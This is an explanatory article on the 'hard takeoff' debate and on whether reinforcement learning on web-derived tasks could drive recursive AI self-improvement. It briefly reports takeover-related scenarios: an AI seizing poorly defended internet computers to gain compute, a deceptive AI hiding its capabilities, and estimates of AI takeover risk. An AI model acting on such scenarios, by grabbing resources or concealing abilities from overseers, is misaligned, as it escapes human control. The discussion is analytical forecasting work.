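# The "hard takeoff" scenario and the role of reinforcement learning on web-scale tasks

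## What a hard takeoff is, and how language models are trained

A hard takeoff is a rise of artificial intelligence from about human level to far beyond it within minutes to months, too fast for outsiders to respond. "Fast takeoff" and "FOOM" (a word meant to sound like something going up) mean nearly the same thing. A soft takeoff is the same rise over years or decades, which gives governments, rival companies and researchers time to notice and respond.

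The idea dates from the 1960s. It now mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. On one account, developers give a model a near-unlimited supply of tasks from the internet, score its attempts automatically and train it towards the attempts that scored well. The model then gets good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, and progress keeps accelerating. Whether this would be a hard takeoff depends partly on what "hard" means, since people have used the word in at least three ways.

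### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) quotes his claim that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added that this holds only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

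The steps in Good's argument imply that machines would keep improving, but only the word "explosion" implies that they would do so quickly. A machine that needed thirty years to design a successor one per cent better than itself would satisfy every premise, and nobody would call the result an explosion. Davidson and colleagues, who use the same term, don't set a threshold for how fast progress must be to qualify, since any threshold would be fairly arbitrary. Good also expected developers to take a different route. He thought they would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and his paper offers a theory of how groups of neurons embody memory and meaning. Developers built language models without much help from any such theory.

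The process Good had in mind is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even better. If each round makes the next one faster, progress accelerates, and this acceleration is called an intelligence explosion.

### Three meanings of "hard"

In the plainest sense, how hard a takeoff is depends on how long it takes. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured that time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, summarizes his scheme this way: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Theـduration matters because it determines how long people have to react.

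Later writers set different boundaries. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument took place, calls a takeoff hard if it takes minutes, days or months and soft if it takes years or decades. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years. An eight-month takeoff is therefore hard by the wiki's definition, moderate by Bostrom's and slow by the textbook's.

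The measured speed of a takeoff also depends on where the count starts. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson gave about a 50% chance that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to being able to do all of them. When he counted from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development instead, the chance fell to about 30%. The forecast of events was the same, but AI research would be further along in its automation than the rest of the economy, so a count based on the whole economy starts later.

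"Hard" has also meant that the takeoff is concentrated in one place. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson argued against what he called a local explosion. He described the typical case as a single AI system and a small supporting team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finding one big innovation in software architecture and getting far ahead of everyone else (reproduced in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

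Hanson's objection began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help to improve each other, keep the gains to itself, and expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. Hanson granted that tools do improve each other, but argued that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have changed the growth rate of the world economy. The nearest real case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that a useful tool needs, which usually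 come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was never closed, because better software did not change the human brain, which did the inventing. An AI that can redesign its own way of thinking does change the inventor, so he argued that the history of human tool-building is a poor guide to it. His claim applies only to systems past some threshold of competence; a weaker system could no more redesign itself than a chimpanzee could rewrite its own brain. The disagreement is largely about whether better AI needs a few deep insights, which one team might find and keep to itself, or many shallow ones, which would spread to other teams.

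Hanson extrapolated from earlier changes in growth rates to a world economy that might double every month or so. His side of the debate is often called "slow", which is misleading given that speed. His scenario counts as soft only because the growth would be spread over many firms and countries. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which starts from Good's paragraph, likewise distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of the economy.

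The remaining meaning of "hard takeoff" is a break from the trend. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that a takeoff counts as slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the two men's later dispute. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds a remarkable thing, someone usually builds a slightly worse one, and a slightly worse version of a transformative technology is still worth a great deal. By this reasoning, growth should pass through a period of extraordinary speed before becoming much faster still.

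The limited historical evidence mostly fits Christiano's view. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output figures for those millennia are reconstructions, so these exceptions and some of the evidence for the general pattern are uncertain.

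Yudkowsky answered that regulators can keep a half-capable AI out of the economy for years, so that its effects never show up in output, that a deceptive AI might hide what it can do, and that some inventions, such as the nuclear bomb, have no useful weaker version. His favourite example was the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change in brains led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for a long time, whereas AI companies select for usefulness and will adopt easy improvements as soon as they find them. Christiano seems to have the better argument on this analogy, and the blog's author concluded that the chimpanzee example should not count for much. Christiano's reply leaves open whether there are improvements that companies want but cannot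 find until some late discovery.

A smooth curve can still be steep. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep.

### One curve, two verdicts

An invented example shows how much the meanings can differ. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives, and the example uses the same split to keep the arithmetic simple. AI capability is the value of the work that all AI systems can do in a year, on a scale where human output stays at 100. It starts at 0.1 and grows fivefold every year, with no jumps. The example also assumes that all AI capability is put to use as soon as it exists.

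| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100.5 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 102.5 | 2% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 10% |
| 4 | 62.5 | 162.5 | 44% |
| 5 | 312.5 | 412.5 | 154% |

If 100 is a crude stand-in for human level and 10,000 is far beyond it, AI takes almost three years to get from one to the other. That is a soft takeoff by LessWrong's timescale and a moderate one by Bostrom's. Capability grows by the same factor every year, so there is no break in the trend.

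Christiano's test gives the opposite result. The first one-year doubling of world output starts about 3.6 years in, when output is only 133. No four-year doubling has come before it, so the takeoff is fast. If the yearly multiplier is two and a half instead of five, the first one-year doubling starts when world output has reached 300, up from about 105 four years earlier, and the takeoff is slow. Both curves are smooth exponentials. The test measures how abruptly AI goes from a negligible share of the economy to most of it, and with these assumptions the result changes at a multiplier of about three. Delays in putting AI to work would, if anything, hold output flat for longer and make the eventual jump look sharper.

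As for concentration, the table fits one company as well as it fits fifty.

### Takeoff and self-improvement are separate questions

A hard takeoff and recursive self-improvement can each happen without the other, though people often treat them as one idea. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, called self-improvement the biggest factor but "nowhere near being the only such factor". Another is a sudden gain in resources. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that is improving so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a much larger cluster. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, those plans would take five years instead of fifty, without any improvement to its design. A third factor is an overhang, meaning a stock of something useful that nobody yet knows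 how to use. For example, if fast computers are already plentiful when somebody finds the right algorithm, it can run on them immediately.

Participants raised a good objection to this in *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence Explosion Kinetics*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter about takeoff speed. An AI that could gain a great deal by reading the internet would probably have read most of it before reaching human level, and a project that could gain from more hardware would probably have bought some. The objection has held up well for text and hardware, since developers have trained their models on a large part of the public internet and on the biggest clusters they could afford. But the account that starts from reinforcement learning has its own overhang, which is the tasks that nobody has yet turned into training material.

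Recursive self-improvement can also be slow, as an example in the same notes shows. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05% of their time. Its next improvement then arrives about 0.05% sooner, which is too small a gain to notice. The feedback matters only near what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which a system's own work, rather than other people's, drives most of its further improvement.

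Delays remain past that point. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. Better chip designs take many more months to manufacture in useful numbers, and new factories take years to build. An AI that learns from events in the physical world has to wait for them to happen. The loop may also be too weak to keep accelerating, in which case automating the research gives a one-off speed-up that later fades.

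### Pretraining

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities. To write an answer, the computer picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

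Developers set most of those numbers in pretraining, which means training a model to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a very large body of writing, now many trillions of tokens long. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. To predict the next line of a proof or a computer program well, a model has to learn a good deal about proofs and programs, and pretrained models do. But the target is always what somebody wrote, whether that was a correct solution or a common mistake.

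### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well rather than towards matching existing text. Each task comes in an environment, which also includes the tools, data and verifier needed to attempt and score it. The verifier is the program, answer key or judging model that assigns the score, which is called the reward.

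Suppose the task is to repair a bug in a piece of software. The environment holds a copy of the code, a command line for running it, and a set of tests. One training step then goes like this:

1. The model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same task, say eight. Chance enters into each choice of token, so the attempts differ. In one the model reads the error message first; in another it rewrites the wrong file.
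2. The verifier runs the tests on each result and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Say two attempts pass.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward, here 0.25, from each attempt's own. The two successes come out at +0.75 and the six failures at −0.25.
4. It changes the parameters to make every token in the successful rollouts somewhat more likely, and every token in the failed ones somewhat less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

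In symbols, the change in the parameters is proportional to the sum of (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(*i*) over all rollouts *i*. Here *rᵢ* is the reward of rollout *i*, *r̄* is the average reward, and ∇ log *p*(*i*) is the direction to move the parameters to make that rollout more probable. Methods used in practice add refinements, mainly to keep any one step from changing the model too much. Developers repeat the step thousands of times, over many tasks.

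If all eight attempts at a task pass, or all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Useful tasks are therefore ones that the current model solves only some of the time. As the model improves, it begins to solve these tasks on every attempt, and they stop being useful for training.

Reinforcement learning also gets much less feedback per token than pretraining. Pretraining on a 20,000-token text provides 20,000 corrections, one at each position, while a 20,000-token rollout provides a single number, which the method spreads over useful and pointless steps alike. But reinforcement learning does not require anyone to have written down the solution, or even to know it, as long as the verifier can check whether an answer is right. A model can in principle find methods that appear nowhere in its training text, and much of the case for a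 takeoff by this route depends on this difference from pretraining.

Reinforcement learning is much older than language models. DeepMind used it to train Go programs that beat the best human players. Its first large-scale use on language models was to make them helpful and polite. For the models that led to ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI paid people to compare answers, trained a second model to predict their preferences, and used the predictions as the reward. This method improved the models' behaviour more than their abilities, and it depended on human judgements.

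In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its training method. In the core training on mathematics and programming, simple programs replaced human judges by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running the code against tests. Other laboratories had similar models within months. They then moved from single questions to longer tasks, in which a model uses a command line, a browser or other software over many steps.

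### Two measures of capability

The scale in the invented example doesn't exist in real life, so arguments about whether progress is speeding up rely mainly on two other measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare models that have few tests in common. The second is the AECI, a version of the ECI that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calculates itself.

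A model's time horizon, a measure from the independent evaluator METR, is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length here means how long a skilled person takes, regardless of how long the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

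## The argument from near-unlimited tasks to a sudden rise in capability

The account of a hard takeoff through reinforcement learning has five premises:

1. Developers can get training tasks from the internet almost without limit.
2. They can score attempts at those tasks automatically, and well enough to train on.
3. A model's capability keeps rising as developers give it more of this training.
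4. The skill it gains extends to AI research.
5. Faster AI research feeds back into better models strongly enough to make capability rise suddenly.

If any premise is false, the argument fails, though a takeoff could still come by another route. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance.

Some of the premises can be weaker than they sound. Developers need only enough tasks and enough improvement to produce a model that does AI research about as well as current researchers, and neither has to be endless. The sudden rise comes entirely from the feedback in premise 5. Without it, the model would improve as its developers spent more on training, and there is a limit to how fast they can raise that spending.

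Few writers defend the whole chain. Most either discuss tasks and training without extending the argument to AI research, or begin with automated research.

### Who holds which premises

The best-known case for the first three premises is an analogy with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a model and then trained it further for each job. GPT-3 was trained on so much more text that it could do many jobs when given a few examples, often better than the specialised models. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that reinforcement learning was still at the earlier stage, because developers trained models on a narrow set of environments and the models performed poorly outside them. They argued that training across thousands of varied environments should produce a model that picks up new tasks quickly.

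Barnett and colleagues estimate how much training this would take by starting from DeepSeek's R1, which trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, those problems would take a person about six years of non-stop work, whereas writing the text GPT-3 was trained on would take tens of thousands of years. A reinforcement learning run on the scale of a leading model's pretraining would use about a thousand times as much computation as R1's. If developers reused each task as often as DeepSeek did, they would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, which Barnett and colleagues round up to 10,000. They compare this to the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V. The comparison is loose because the estimate counts years of non-stop work, and a programmer's working year has less than a quarter as many hours.

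The analogy with GPT-3 is weakest on the supply of tasks. GPT-3's training text already existed in usable form, but a task also needs a verifier. Barnett and colleagues would get most of their tasks by having models rebuild existing software, and they admit that writing good tests for this takes a lot of engineering. Ten thousand years of software tasks would also be much less varied than GPT-3's training text. They doubt that this training would lead to full automation of human work, since a model could become an excellent programmer and still be poor at management or at planning outside software. Their company, Mechanize, was hiring engineers to build training environments, so it had a commercial interest in the forecast.

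Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, defend a broader version of the same premises. David Silver led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that can still improve a strong model, and that a model will quickly outgrow any fixed method of generating more data. They propose that AI agents learn instead from the results of their own actions, in the physical world as well as online.

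Silver and Sutton want rewards to be based on measured consequences instead of human opinions. A person scoring a model's plans can't reward a good idea they don't recognise, so human scoring limits what the model can learn. Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible signals, including costs, error rates, exam results, profits and heart rates, and suggest combining them according to what a user wants. But developers need more than a list of available measurements to create a reward they can safely train on. Profit and "likes" are easy to count, for example, but people have long gamed both.

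Silver and Sutton barely discuss AI research. They mention self-improvement only to point out that the time needed for physical experiments, such as drug trials, might slow it down. This would slow an AI learning medicine much more than one learning to train language models, because the second can run its experiments on a computer.

Yao claims in *The Second Half* that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", meaning that the same recipe now works for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and using a mouse and keyboard. But a recipe that works in many fields does not necessarily produce skills that carry over between them. If only the recipe is general, developers still have to build tasks and verifiers for AI research itself. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* treats the sparse feedback in reinforcement learning as a serious handicap,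 which is a reason to doubt that capability will keep rising at a price developers can afford.

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that much of an AI researcher's day consists of jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and that current models can work independently for that long. This is good evidence about the routine part of research, but weaker evidence about deciding which experiments are worth running.

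*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, comes closest to stating the whole argument. In it, a company called OpenBrain concentrates on building AIs that speed up AI research. OpenBrain keeps training its models by reinforcement learning on a growing collection of tasks, the models take over more of the research, and during 2027 they go from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The scenario draws on trend extrapolations and expert feedback, but the web's supply of tasks plays no special part in it, and OpenBrain also pays people for data and builds enormous data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI of this kind, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

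Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the year-long takeoff in the scenario would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. That would still be extremely fast, but outsiders would have more time to respond.

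### AlphaGo Zero

As a precedent, people who make this argument most often cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. It started with only the rules and random moves, and trained without any human games. After three days and about 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games of a match against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before.

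AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to assign a probability to each possible move in a position and estimate who would win. Before each move, a search used the network to look ahead through many possible continuations, and it usually found a better move than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network towards the moves chosen by the search and the actual result of the game. As the network improved, the search found better moves for it to learn from.

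Language models can improve in a similar way. The pseudonymous writer gwern (2025) suggested that much of the point of a model like OpenAI's o1 was to produce training data for its successor. When o1 reaches a right answer, developers can remove the dead ends that came before it and train the next model on the rest. In early 2025, some observers compared the rapid improvement of OpenAI's models to the steady rise in AlphaGo's ratings.

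AlphaGo Zero had some large advantages over a model that trains on web tasks, including a perfect simulator. A short program can work out exactly what the board looks like after any move, so DeepMind could run millions of games quickly, and the search could try a move and take it back. An agent that emails a customer can't take the email back, and it has to wait for the reply. Developers can build copies of websites for models to practise on, but this takes work, and the copies may behave differently from the originals.

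Go also had an exact reward. The rules determine who has won, and a program can't get the reward without winning. Very few things that people do on the internet have such an exact reward.

AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did, and the games stayed at a useful level of difficulty without extra work. This advantage is the hardest to reproduce with web tasks. The difficulty of a web task is fixed when it is made, so developers have to keep finding or generating harder ones.

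Formal mathematics has some of these advantages. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write proofs in a language that a computer can check, so it had an exact reward and a perfect simulator. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. Software with good tests comes fairly close to these conditions, but most office work doesn't. Silver and Sutton concede that agents like AlphaGo Zero never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended real-world problems. They think agents can do so now because language models have supplied the breadth that the game-playing programs lacked.

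AlphaGo Zero is a precedent for only part of the argument. It practised Go, but DeepMind's staff designed the network, the search and the training method, and the program changed none of them. Its success shows how far practice can take a system when the tasks and rewards are ideal, which bears on the first three premises. It is not evidence that skill carries over to AI research, or that faster research feeds back strongly into further progress. Even with ideal tasks and rewards, its rating climbed steeply for about a day and a half and much more slowly after that.

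AlphaGo Zero's famous three-day climb from random play exaggerates how quickly computer Go improved. Programmers had been working on the game since the 1960s, and by early 2017 another version, AlphaGo Master, was already beating the best human players. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. This was a clear improvement on a program that was already superhuman, but the three-day climb mostly covered levels that earlier programs had already reached. A hard takeoff would require the best system in the world to improve at something like the speed of that climb.

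### The case for gradual change

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, because one company had reached superhuman play with a fairly simple design and without using accumulated human expertise. Hanson replied that simple, general tools have long outperformed people at particular jobs. Computers are superhuman at sorting lists and fitting a line to data, but nobody thinks those methods brought human-level AI close. He expected human-level AI to need many more such tools.

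Language models have weakened Hanson's reply, since a single system now does an enormous range of work. But they acquired that range from a huge quantity of human writing, which is closer to Hanson's picture of accumulated knowledge than to a machine that works everything out alone, so neither side now seems to have the stronger case.

Christiano argues that change will be gradual because a slightly worse version of any remarkable technology usually comes first. This argument applies to reinforcement learning, since companies increase their spending on it in steps and release models along the way. If more training just produces more capability, each release should be somewhat better than the last, with no single enormous jump.

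2025 was a reasonable test of this because laboratories greatly increased their reinforcement learning. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year. For instance, models might have reached a time horizon of eight hours by August, but they didn't. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record, so progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on its own produces a sudden rise. It is weaker evidence about the feedback premise, because AI was doing much less of the research at the time.

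The historical record also suggests that technological progress is usually gradual, with some striking exceptions. AI Impacts examined nearly forty technological trends and found ten events that each produced more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single jump. The first nuclear weapons did this for the energy released per unit weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable did it for the time a message took to cross the ocean. Because the researchers looked for trends that might contain a jump, such jumps are probably rarer than ten in forty suggests.

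So big jumps are uncommon, but not rare enough to dismiss. This evidence is also only partly relevant to the five-premise argument, because it concerns sudden breaks from a trend, usually the arrival of a new device, whereas a feedback loop would steepen the trend without a break. The industrial revolution is arguably a better comparison than the atomic bomb, and it took generations. Whether a software feedback loop could run much faster depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which favours acceleration.

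### The forecasts of autumn 2026

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had said in August that its forecasts had hardly changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

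On November 10 the group substantially revised its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

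The two forecasts depend on different premises. One of the group's methods extends the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration and still gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Another extends the speed-ups that AI company staff report in their own work and puts the date in mid-2028. Both results require AI to keep getting better at research, but they don't require the feedback to get stronger. Going from there to automating all white-collar work within months probably does require stronger feedback.

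None of the group's methods starts from the number of tasks on the internet, and a shortage of tasks would affect them only if it slowed the next few AI models. The group's record is also a reason for caution. Three months earlier, the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report had less than a 4% chance under even its most aggressive model, and the group has not worked out why the model was wrong.

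Christiano's forecast is more surprising, given his history as the leading defender of gradual takeoff. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and said the risk of AI taking over within that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants laboratories to immediately stop working on better algorithms.

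Christiano's reasoning rests mainly on the feedback premise. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is the growing automation of AI development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour going into it. He may still hold his older view that progress is continuous. But if superintelligence arrived within a year and quickly transformed the economy, that would count as a fast takeoff by his own 2018 test, since world output is far from doubling in four years.

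Patel changed his mind even more visibly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had been puzzled by people who expected human-like AI soon but were also enthusiastic about reinforcement learning. Companies were paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this effort was wasted if models would soon learn on the job as people do, and that otherwise human-level AI was not close.

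The dilemma was a good one, and models still seem to be weak at learning on the job. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on repeated plays of the complex game Earthborne Rangers and found little evidence that they learned from experience. By November, though, Patel had an answer to his own objection. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He argued that models don't have to learn everything on the job if they can first become excellent at AI research, because they could then invent models that learn better. His argument depends on that last step, on AI research resembling the mathematics that models already do well, as he thinks it does, and on there being good automatic measures of progress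 in AI research.

The machine learning researcher Cindy Wu argued that most of the work of building general AI consists of turning vague goals into measures that a model can improve on without gaming them. Patel (2026) answers this objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replying that researchers already have several such measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures are sensible, but ones that are useful for comparing models today could stop being useful once thousands of AI researchers are trying to push them up, so Patel seems to have only partly answered Wu's objection.

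Others accept most of the argument but disagree about how likely a sudden rise is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, and notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot. He also thinks forecasters should have updated months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying about themselves. The new forecasts rely heavily on the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had drawn on independent sources.

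Ege Erdil, who helped write the "GPT-3 moment" essay and now works at Google DeepMind, expects a great deal from reinforcement learning but doubts that AI will speed up its own development so sharply. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI systems with a fixed amount of computing power would improve their own software fast enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a strong feedback loop, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on Steam and fold laundry at roughly human speed.

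## Turning the internet into training tasks

The internet holds an enormous amount of text, software and working websites, but very little of it is a training task. A recipe page has no question attached, and most questions on forums have no answer that a program could check. To turn this material into tasks, developers have to add an instruction and a verifier, and often an environment for the model to act in. The premise that tasks are nearly unlimited assumes that machines can add these parts cheaply.

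Developers have tried five approaches: making quiz questions out of documents, rewarding a model for reasoning its way to the next piece of a text, sending agents to live websites, having models rebuild existing programs, and paying specialists to build practice environments. Tasks from the later approaches in this list are generally closer to real work, but also scarcer and more expensive.

### Questions made from documents

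Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Webscale-RL*, describe an automated way to turn documents into questions with short answers. They ran it on about a million documents, mostly from web crawls and Wikipedia, with some mathematics and computer code. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it did the work in four steps:

1. Discard pages that are mostly menus and footers, and fragments that make no sense on their own.
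2. Assign each remaining page to a subject, and name up to three kinds of reader who might care about it.
3. Write a question from each reader's point of view, with an answer of a few words taken from the page.
4. Check that the page supports the answer and that the question doesn't give it away.

One of the pages was Wikipedia's article on Alterna Bank, a Canadian bank that operates mainly online. GPT-4.1 wrote a question for a financial analyst about whether the bank is a member of the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation (it is). It wrote another for a commerce student about what is notable about how customers access their accounts, compared with most other online banks. The answer is that they can use some accounts through branches. The model being trained receives the question without the article and makes 16 attempts to answer it. A judging model gives each attempt a reward of 1 if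 it matches the stored answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Neither question needs much reasoning. A model with no information about Alterna Bank could get the first right by guessing "yes", and anyone who knows what online banks usually lack could guess the second fairly easily. Both are the paper's own examples, so they are probably not among the worst in the set.

The method produced 1.2 million question-answer pairs, and Cen and colleagues used 150,000 of them to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 52.1. Continued pretraining on the original documents raised it only to 48.3, and continued pretraining on documents cleaned up with the best of three methods raised it to 48.7. The largest gain was on a set of competition mathematics problems, from 47.6 to 58.0, while the coding scores hardly changed.

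The paper claims that this training can match continued pretraining with up to 100 times fewer tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training on questions made from about 10 million tokens of text helped as much as continued pretraining on a billion. But that comparison counts only tokens in the source documents. The model also writes up to 2,560 tokens in each of its 16 attempts, or about 41,000 tokens per question, and the judging model then has to assess every attempt. Cen and colleagues call the judging a bottleneck. The result is good evidence that this training can get more out of a given amount of text, which matters if text is running out, but it doesn't mean that the training takes a hundredth of the compute.

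This approach could produce many more questions. One public collection of web text contains more than three billion documents, which would yield about 3.6 billion questions at 1.2 per document. But a leading model has probably already trained on most of those pages. It would answer many of the questions correctly on every attempt, which makes them useless for training.

### Predicting text as a reasoning task

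Other researchers don't use questions. They have the model predict what comes next in a text, so any text can supply the answers. Three methods from 2025 have the model reason before it predicts, and they differ mainly in how they reward the prediction.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) require an exact match in a method they call Reinforcement Pre-Training. In one of their examples, the text "Electric force grows with charge" continues with the word "size". The model writes out some reasoning, then guesses the next word, and gets a reward of 1 if the guess matches the original letter for letter. "Magnitude" would be equally good physics but would get no reward. Because the match must be exact, a simple program can check it, which leaves little room for cheating.

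Many words are predictable without any thought, so Dong and colleagues used a small model to pick out the uncertain positions and trained only on those. On the hardest positions, their model predicted 23.8% of tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the model they started from. It was also a better starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning, after which it scored 58.3 on a set of checkable questions, compared with 52.7 for the original. However, the training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and Dong and colleagues left open whether the method works as well on ordinary web pages.

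In RLP, a method from Nvidia, the reward is the amount by which thinking helped. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, define it as

*r* = log *p*(next token | text so far, thought) − log *p̄*(next token | text so far)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the real next token after thinking, and *p̄* is the probability from a slightly out-of-date average of the same model that doesn't think first. Suppose a thought raises the probability of "size" from 10% to 40%. The reward is then log 4, or about 1.39. If the thought lowers it to 5%, the reward is about −0.69. The reward can therefore be positive whenever a thought makes the right word more likely, even if the model would still have guessed another one. There is no verifier, and in principle every position in every document can supply a reward, although the experiments used one random position per document.

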